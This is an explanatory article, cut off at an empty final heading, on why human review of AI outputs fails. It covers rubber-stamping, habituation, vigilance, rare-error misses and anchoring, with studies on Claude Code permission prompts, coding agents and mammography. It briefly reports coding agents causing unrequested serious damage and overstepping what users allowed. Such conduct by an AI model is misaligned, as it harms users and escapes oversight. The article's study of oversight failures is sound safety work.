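# How human-in-the-loop AI systems fail: rubber-stamp review, over-automation and drift after successful tests

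## The parts of a human-in-the-loop system and the points where it can fail

In a human-in-the-loop system, an AI proposes an output or action, and a human reviewer can approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Radiologists check AI readings of head scans this way, programmers check AI-written code, and office staff check claims and payments. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many organisations treat the reviewer as the last safeguard against a bad output.

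A human-in-the-loop system can fail even with a reviewer in place. The reviewer may have stopped checking, may check carefully but on a screen that doesn't show the fault, or may never receive the case. The AI may have worked from outdated facts. The system may also have changed since it passed its tests, because someone replaced the model or changed a tool.

The phrase "human in the loop" does little to distinguish these failures. A typical definition requires only that human input be kept in the process "at some level", which *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the loop metaphor, dismisses as practically meaningless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a sharper distinction from the researchers Baum and Laux. A person is in the loop if the process produces no output without them, and on the loop if they stand outside it and can step in to correct it. For example,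 a clerk whose click releases each payment is in the loop, while a supervisor who watches payments go out and can halt them is on the loop.

### One refund, step by step

An imaginary online shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day. An assistant built on a large language model uses the order records and the shop's refund policy to propose a decision on each request. A clerk approves the proposals, and a payment tool sends the money. One customer wants $60 back for a kettle that arrived broken.

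The system first assembles the context, which is the information the model gets for this one decision. It pulls the order record and the customer's message, and a search step called retrieval finds the relevant policy document. The record may be out of date, for example if a colleague refunded the same kettle by phone an hour ago, and retrieval may return last year's policy or the one for another country. If either happens, every later step can work correctly and still rely on wrong facts.

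Next the model proposes a $60 refund for damage in transit. It can misread the policy, get the amount wrong, or hallucinate, that is, present an invented fact in the same confident tone as a real one.

An escalation rule then determines which cases are sent to a human reviewer (escalated) and which proceed automatically. The shop might escalate every case, only refunds above $100, or only cases where the assistant reports low confidence. The rule fails when a case that needed human review proceeds without it.

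If the case is escalated, the clerk sees a display, probably with a short summary, an amount and a button. It may leave out the record that would have exposed the mistake. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* points out that a reviewer's assessment is only useful if their judgment is at least partly independent of the system. A clerk who sees only what the assistant selected has little basis for independent judgment.

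With 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift, the clerk has about 29 seconds to decide each one. The clerk may rubber-stamp a proposal, which means approving it without an examination that could have revealed an error. The clerk may also examine the case but accept a wrong proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Or the clerk may reject a valid refund.

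Even when the clerk correctly approves a payment, the payment tool can make a mistake when it runs. It can pay twice, pay the wrong account, or read 60 dollars as 60 cents because an engineer changed its input format.

Last, the system logs the outcome. If the log records only "approved", no one can work out later which policy version the model used or what was on the clerk's screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing AI systems that act over many steps requires a record of their actions, not of their predictions. The refund log is also biased, since customers who receive too much money seldom complain.

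### How many errors get through

The error rate, e, is the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong before any review. The review share, q, is the share of proposals that reach a reviewer. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong proposals reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops. An escaped error is a wrong proposal that takes effect.

Suppose the assistant makes N proposals. Then eN of them are wrong. If escalation does not depend on whether a proposal is wrong, a share q of the wrong ones reaches the clerk, which is qeN, and the clerk stops hqeN. What remains is eN − hqeN, and dividing by N gives

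escaped-error rate = e(1 − qh)

Suppose 2% of the shop's proposed refunds are wrong (e = 0.02), and the clerk sees every proposal (q = 1) and catches four in five of the wrong ones (h = 0.8). The rate of wrong refunds that go out is then 0.02 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4% of proposals. Of 20 wrong refunds a day, the clerk stops 16 and 4 go out.

The formula uses only the product of q and h, so a clerk who sees half the cases and catches every error in them leaves 10 wrong refunds a day, the same as a clerk who sees every case and misses half the errors. Of the faults described above, bad context and bad reasoning raise e, a poor escalation rule lowers q, and a poor display or a hurried clerk lowers h. The formula doesn't include tool failures after approval, so the true number of bad payments can be higher than 4.

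The assumption about escalation is the fragile part. Shops write escalation rules to send wrong proposals to the clerk more often than right ones. When a rule does this, or does the opposite, q in the formula has to be the share of *wrong* proposals that reach the clerk, not the share of all proposals. Suppose the rule escalates 300 of the 1,000 cases. If it picks them at random, the clerk sees 6 of the 20 wrong proposals and stops 4.8 on average, so 15.2 escape. If it detects errors well and sends 15 of the 20, only 8 escape. But if the assistant tends to be most confident where it is wrong, perhaps 2 of the 20 reach the clerk and 18.4 escape. The clerk's workload and skill are the same in all three scenarios.

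*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. Each system read a patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a confidence threshold determined which verdicts would go to a clinician. The paper calculated reliability as the share of verdicts accepted automatically times their accuracy, plus the share sent for review times the success rate of review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Yet to qualify at a target of 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

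The difference came mostly from how well each model's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one of each, Sonnet 5 put more confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where chance would give 50%. Chatrath and colleagues warn that comparisons at a single target are noisy, because a system that states only a few distinct confidence values can overshoot. A bigger limitation is that they assumed review would resolve 90% of the cases sent to it and did not measure the clinicians. They note that a selective rule may send the reviewer systematically harder cases, in which case h would change with the threshold.

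Sometimes stated confidence is hardly any use. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had online participants and a small 2025 model, GPT-5-mini, answer the same questions, then used calibrated confidence scores to choose whose answer to keep. The combination scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. The model's confidence was much the same on its right and wrong answers, so it could not be used to pick out the errors. There was also little room for improvement, because the model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Trained specialists might do better than recruits from an online panel, but the system would still have to send them the right cases.

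### Two standards for calling review a success

Whether a catch rate of 0.8 is good depends on the standard used. One standard is that the AI and reviewer together do better than the AI alone, and another is that they do no worse than the person alone. Both seem reasonable, but the same system can meet one and fail the other.

Suppose the clerk got 5% of refund decisions wrong when working alone, and now approves all of the assistant's decisions unread. The pair errs 2% of the time, the same as the assistant alone, so it meets the second standard but fails the first. Suppose instead that the clerk got only 0.3% wrong alone and catches 80% of the assistant's errors. The pair then errs 0.4% of the time, which is a fifth of the assistant's rate but still worse than the clerk alone, at least if errors are all that matter. A manager who says that accuracy has risen since the switch to "AI with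 human approval" is using the second standard, which the pair can meet even if the clerk never reads anything.

The formula can't show review doing harm because it counts only escaped errors, but reviewers also block good proposals. If the clerk wrongly refuses 2% of the 980 correct refunds, that adds about 20 mistakes a day to the 4 that escape, making about 24 in total, compared with 20 with no clerk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a multidisciplinary framework, that oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases. The most demanding form of effective oversight they describe is synergy, which requires the human and the AI together to outperform either one alone.

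People working with AI seem rarely to outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Pairs did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). Where the experiment had also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of the human and the AI by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The studies differ enormously, and many concern writing or making things, not approving them, so the averages are a poor guide to any one refund desk. Because the second comparison uses the better of the two, it does not show how often a pair did worse than the AI. Only 171 of the effects allowed that comparison, so most of this research cannot show whether the person improved on the machine.

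A human-AI pair can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone without catching many of the model's errors. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which their model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain came mainly on questions where the model's suggestion was correct, where accuracy rose 17.4 points. When the suggestion was wrong, the rise of 5.3 points was not statistically significant.

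### From the control room to the software agent

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry long before language models, writing about process plant operators with examples from the flight deck. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the remaining tasks and monitor the machine. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

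Watching fails because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over fails because skill fades without use. An expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a beginner again, yet must step in when something unusual is going wrong. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

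A company installs a machine because it makes decisions better than a person does, then asks a person to confirm that it is deciding well. If the person's judgment was not good enough to make the decision, they have no clear basis for accepting or rejecting the machine's. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to the refund desk. Plant operators and pilots may have seconds to react, but a refund can wait until tomorrow, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The clerk's time pressure comes from the queue, which the shop could shorten. Fading skill is still a problem, and so is judgment, because a clerk hired after the shop adopted the assistant may never have decided a refund from scratch.

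Then came agents, which act as well as advise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop of planning, acting through its tools, observing the result and repeating. The software around the model can insert approval checkpoints. An agent told to clear the refund queue might search the records, email a customer, correct an address and issue a payment, and any of those steps might need to be stopped.

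Reviewing an agent's actions is a different job from checking one prediction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that builds on Bainbridge, that intermediate actions arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished and clicks through permission requests until approval fatigue sets in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and calls approval of each action in a long task impossible by construction.

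Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, fit this picture. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users grant it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt it more often when something looks odd. So they seem to drift from being in the loop to being on the loop. That could be sensible or careless, depending on whether they interrupt at the right moments, which a count of interruptions doesn't measure.

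### What overseeing an agent consists of

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the closest look at the work itself, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most were heavy users of coding agents, so the study mostly describes well-equipped enthusiasts.

They did much of their oversight before the agent acted. They wrote standing instructions and lists of things it must never delete, which the researchers call a priori control. They also drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves (co-planning). This work is aimed at lowering e in the formula and does not directly affect h.

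People rarely watched the agent while it ran. Most never read its reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly glanced at it. One reason may be that the tasks were small and often took under a minute, so there was little to watch. Monitoring would matter more for agents that run longer.

The developers talked most about the remaining step, reviewing the code after the agent had finished. They found this hard because code written by someone else takes longer to understand, and they felt they had to reread everything each time the agent fixed something. One developer on a larger shared system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions. Others, who were building prototypes, let the agent work freely.

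Between those extremes they used shortcuts. They skimmed, took a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and took passing tests as evidence that the code was right. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent because they had nothing to check it against. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an overwhelming task rather than laziness, which is fair, but interviews cannot measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". For that feature q was 1, but h is unknown.

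## Why reviewers stop examining what they approve

Anthropic has measured the missing number, h, for people approving a coding agent's commands, a job close to that developer's. By default, Claude Code used to require the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The company suspected that many people clicked "approve" without reading, so it arranged for paid testers to be shown a dangerous command.

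### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed. The swapped prompt was a seeded error, a known error placed among real cases to test whether the reviewer catches it.

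The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, so h was 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that judges each action) decides in the user's place. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Both stopped 137 and both missed 110. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, which is worse than their average. Adding them as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

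Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track anyone's decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Even early in a session, about five out of six dangerous commands got through, so tiring of prompts during the session can explain only a small part of the misses.

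Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it announced in the same post that auto mode would become the default on most individual and team plans. It also built the classifier, and it doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge whether they were the kind the classifier handles well. The testers would lose nothing if a folder were deleted in somebody else's test environment, and stopping to think would delay the task. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, however. Developers guarding their own files would probably do better than 13.6%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

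Some evidence from real projects shows that people let damaging actions through on their own work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious damage that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference between the two figures is harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task.

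Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands blocked, for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. This is the most important omission, because a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that, on other data, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Those figures describe an earlier version, but they make it unlikely that the 89% came from blocking indiscriminately. Anthropic also concedes in the post that for someone who already checks every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

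The testers caught so few dangerous commands that even a generous correction would leave most of those commands approved. At least three things could make a reviewer's attention fail. Harmless prompts may make reviewers respond less to prompts, their attention may fade the longer they work, or they may learn that danger is rare and stop expecting it. All three effects build up over a session, so the drop from 17% to 5% doesn't show how much each contributes, though other research can partly separate them.

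### Habituation and the "proceed" key

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A user stops to read the first permission prompt, but by the hundredth harmless one may click automatically. Many users end this approval fatigue by turning the prompts off. The August post reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

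The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows the harm habituation can do when a prompt occasionally matters. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

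When the machine detected a fault it classed as minor, it paused the treatment. The operator could press "P" for "proceed" up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual didn't explain the numbers. Pauses were common. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified to becoming insensitive to the malfunctions because most didn't involve patient safety. The operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

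In July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to proceed, which was standard procedure, and the machine stopped again. After four presses it shut down fully, and the display still showed that the patient had received no dose. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment.

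Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that operators could no longer press P to continue. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

The following March, in Tyler, Texas, an operator saw "Malfunction 54" and a display showing that the machine had delivered 6 of 202 units. The operator immediately pressed P to proceed, as usual. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio link was broken, so nobody noticed that the patient, already burned, was trying to get off the table. The patient died five months later.

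Habituation explains why the operator in Tyler pressed P so quickly, but not the whole accident. The screen showed an underdose, and the documentation at the clinic described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. Even an operator who studied the display would have found little reason to stop. Three weeks later the same operator was treating another patient when Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and the operator heard a loud noise and ran into the room. The patient still died, because the machine had delivered the overdose before it displayed any message. Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause, but they put most weight on the design's reliance on software for safety. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but separate hardware circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses.

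Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, used the Therac-25 in a 2026 opinion piece for Military Times to argue that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard. Developers who approve a coding agent's commands can fall into the same habit of continuing as the Therac-25 operator, but they have more information, because the prompt shows the actual command and a developer who read it would often recognise the danger. The testers' 13.6% result is therefore harder to excuse than the operator's keypress in Tyler.

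### Attention during a long watch

The second mechanism, which doesn't depend on prompts, is the vigilance decrement, psychologists' term for the fall in people's detection rate as they keep watch. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how he built a laboratory version of the job. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell steeply during the first half hour and more slowly after that.

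Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging people to pay more attention, as an employer might in a memo after reviewers miss errors, had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, the standard framework for such tasks, a miss can result from low sensitivity, which is how well the observer can tell a target from a non-target, or from a strict criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a target. Of two papers from 1963, one found that observers' criterion had become stricter and the other that their sensitivity had fallen. The observer may also have looked away or be thinking about something else. A distracted observer reports fewer real targets and raises fewer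 false alarms, which in the data looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

In Mackworth's task, a double step of the clock hand was gone in a moment, but a refund proposal stays on the screen until the clerk clicks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, whose images remain in view until they choose to move on. The vigilance findings therefore apply most directly to a supervisor on the loop and are at best suggestive for the clerk in the loop. Unlike a radar operator, a tired clerk can take longer over a case, but only if the queue allows it.

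### Rare errors and better AI

For a clerk who has the proposal in view, the rarity of errors may matter more than the length of the shift. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays for a target and varied only how often one appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

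Later experiments found the low-prevalence effect with X-rayed baggage, mammograms and road hazards. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from a non-target, did not reliably change. But their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing here", which means they wanted more evidence before reporting a target.

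The direction of the shift is much better established than its size, and the average is probably too high. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, which is a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most workplaces don't give that feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect there.

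Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest that part of the effect is a lapse of attention. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. The researchers don't claim that it explains the whole effect, because that would be hard to reconcile with twenty years of earlier results. They also gave no feedback, which tends to make the criterion shift smaller, so mind wandering could account for more of the misses. The two accounts can both be right, since one person may need more evidence before reporting an error while another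 has stopped looking.

When a person reviews an AI's output, the targets are the AI's errors, so their prevalence is the AI's error rate, e. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to find, but if the laboratory results carry over, the reviewer also catches a smaller share of them. By the 2005 figures, people viewing 10,000 displays would miss 350 targets if half the displays contained one, and 30 if 1% did. They would miss only 7 at the lower prevalence if they still caught the same share of targets. Making targets fifty times rarer therefore reduces misses only about twelvefold.

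Suppose the refund shop buys a better assistant that gets 0.5% of proposals wrong, down from 2%. The clerk now sees 5 wrong refunds a day instead of 20. If the clerk still catches 80% of them, 1 wrong refund a day goes out. If the catch rate drops to 50%, 2.5 go out, and if it drops to 20%, 4 go out, the same number as with the old model. The laboratory evidence makes a drop that large unlikely, so the number of wrong refunds that go out will usually still fall. But the reviewer contributes less, and the shop can't assume that a catch rate measured under the old model still holds.

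Some of this drop would occur even with a clerk who reasons perfectly. Suppose a delivery address that doesn't match the order is 60 times as common among wrong refunds as among right ones. Under the old assistant there are 49 right proposals for every wrong one, so a refund with a mismatched address has a 60 in 109 chance of being wrong, or 55%. Under the new one there are 199 right proposals for every wrong one, and the chance falls to 60 in 259, or 23%. A clerk who wants to be right as often as possible should refuse the refund in the first case and approve it in the second. In general, such a clerk should refuse only when the evidence is more than (1 − e)/e times as common among wrong refunds as among right ones, where e is the share of proposals that are wrong. That threshold rises as e falls. Approving a refund with a 23% chance of being wrong is a poor decision only if a wrong payment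 costs the shop much more than a needless query. To decide well in that case, the clerk has to know the difference in cost and have time for the query.

The rarity of each kind of error seems to matter, as well as the overall error rate. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a game of looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The very rare items may also have been less familiar, so rarity may not be the only cause. Still, a clerk who often sees wrong amounts but almost never sees a refund sent to a stranger's account could be good at catching wrong amounts and poor at catching misdirected refunds, even though the refunds may cost more.

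### What approval rates can show

Companies nearly always know how often their reviewers approve, but seldom what share of problems they catch. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate alone can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. If 3% of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all proposals, but so does a reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading any. Anthropic's earlier post reported an approval rate of 93%. The later figure could differ because the agent's proposals had improved, because users had stopped reading them, or because the company counted differently.

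Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of those, so the same people are evidently willing to say no. Habituation would help explain the difference, since plans arrive much less often than prompts, and usually when the user has to stop and decide what to do next. The low-prevalence effect would too, because users who often find faults in plans have good reason to keep reading them.

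But users may also reject more plans because plans contain more to object to. Suppose a user objects to each step 3% of the time, independently of the other steps. The chance of objecting to at least one of n steps is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39% at about 16 steps. A user who gave each step of a 16-step plan no more thought than a single prompt would therefore reject plans about as often as Anthropic reports. Rejecting a plan also often means "do it another way" and wastes little work because the agent hasn't started, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work the user has already agreed to.

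Both explanations are probably partly true, and rejection rates can't show how much. Anthropic's experiment tested only prompts. Putting the same dangerous command in a plan for some testers and in a single prompt for others would show whether people catch more errors in plans or just reject plans more often.

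## Why careful reviewers still approve wrong outputs

A reviewer can also examine a wrong proposal properly and still approve it. One clerk at the refund desk confirms the kettle's price, the customer's name and the order date, then approves a refund that a colleague had already paid by phone. None of those checks could have revealed the earlier payment. A second clerk has the evidence on the screen, but first reads that the assistant blames the courier for the damage. That influences how the clerk reads the customer's blurry photo, and they see a dent from the journey. A clerk who had looked at the photo first might have seen wear from years of use.

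Both clerks were paying attention, so shorter shifts and fewer prompts would do little for them.

### What 36 programmers did with 71 silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people responded to known silent defects, which are errors that trigger no warning and pass the available automatic checks. It analysed the work of 36 people with at least basic Python, who each built six short functions with a coding agent. Two of the agent's functions were correct, two visibly failed the automatic checks, and two contained a silent defect. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. One participant recorded nothing on a final task, which left 71 tasks with a silent defect.

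In one task, the function had to total a member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The agent's version also ignored refunds. A reviewer could rerun the supplied example and test a cancelled charge without finding the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced how far the participants got on each task:

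| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | All 71 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after going through all these stages | 9 | 17 | 26 |
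| Fixed it by another route | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed in total | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects and handed in 43 faulty functions. In only 6 of those 43 cases did they rely on the required checks alone, which is the closest anyone came to rubber-stamping. In 23 cases they did extra general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code, which could have caught some errors but had little chance of catching this one. In 5 cases they tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there. In another 5 they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it, whereas a refund clerk in that position could have rejected the proposal.

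The largest group of failures came from people who were willing to check but had no particular fault in mind. More checking of the same kind would not have fixed most of these functions. Some participants understandably responded by asking the agent to check its own work or write the tests, but an agent that has misread a requirement may well write a test that repeats the misreading.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time was spent fixing the defect and testing again after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers need more time. Tasks that took longer on average also didn't always have higher catch rates. The refund task took the least time, 6.1 minutes, and participants caught its defect in 9 of 12 attempts. A task about merging overlapping class times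 took 8.7 minutes, but participants caught its defect in only 1 of 12 attempts. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

This spread, from 8% to 75%, means the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Fix rates also rose with skill, from 17% of the silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

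Participants seldom suspected that they had missed anything. On 34 of the 43 tasks they got wrong (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative. The 16 people who caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave that rating after finding the defect, which may have made them feel more thorough.

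Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three functions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often, though they were no more likely to do extra checking. Part of the gain may have come from participants guessing the study's purpose, as one said the feedback suggested "a trap in the questions". Programmers at work rarely get such a hint, and they may learn of a missed defect months later, if at all.

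A visible failure may have had a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If this effect is real, it would rarely help in ordinary work, where the previous output is nearly always correct. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more catches would have raised the 9% to 27%. Over the whole study, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

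The study is also limited because the functions were short, nobody would ever use them, and participants wore eye-tracking glasses throughout. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. More checking might have helped with the refunds, but it's less clear that it would have helped the eleven people who missed the problem with the class times. They had already spent longer than average without thinking to try two classes that share a boundary.

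### When the AI's answer comes first

The programmers usually had to create the evidence that would expose a defect, but a radiologist reading a mammogram already has the whole image on the screen. If a wrong suggestion still changes the reading, missing evidence can't be the main explanation.

Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) appraises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

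Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who got fewer than 6 of the 12 misleading cases right on average. They may have rejected a few more suggestions than that, since a radiologist can disagree with the suggested rating and then pick another wrong one.

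Either automation bias or anchoring could produce these results. A radiologist with automation bias doesn't search the image, while an anchored one searches it but starts from a first answer, such as "probably benign", and needs strong evidence to move away from it. The ratings alone can't show which process was at work. The difference matters because requiring radiologists to inspect the image might help with automation bias, but anchored radiologists have already inspected it.

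Both processes may occur without AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. If trainees drafted a shop's refund decisions, its clerks might therefore follow the trainees' mistakes too.

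The mammography figures probably overstate the harm in a real clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in systems that clinics use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Readers' score of about 80% with correct suggestions also includes whatever help those suggestions gave, so a fair measure of harm would compare the same readers' scores with wrong suggestions and with none.

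A smaller eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews does make that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The AI had made no false statement about these cancers, but the readers apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. A refund clerk could do the same with a proposal that carries no warning.

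Screening with AI can still find more cancers overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading.

### Physicians who had been warned

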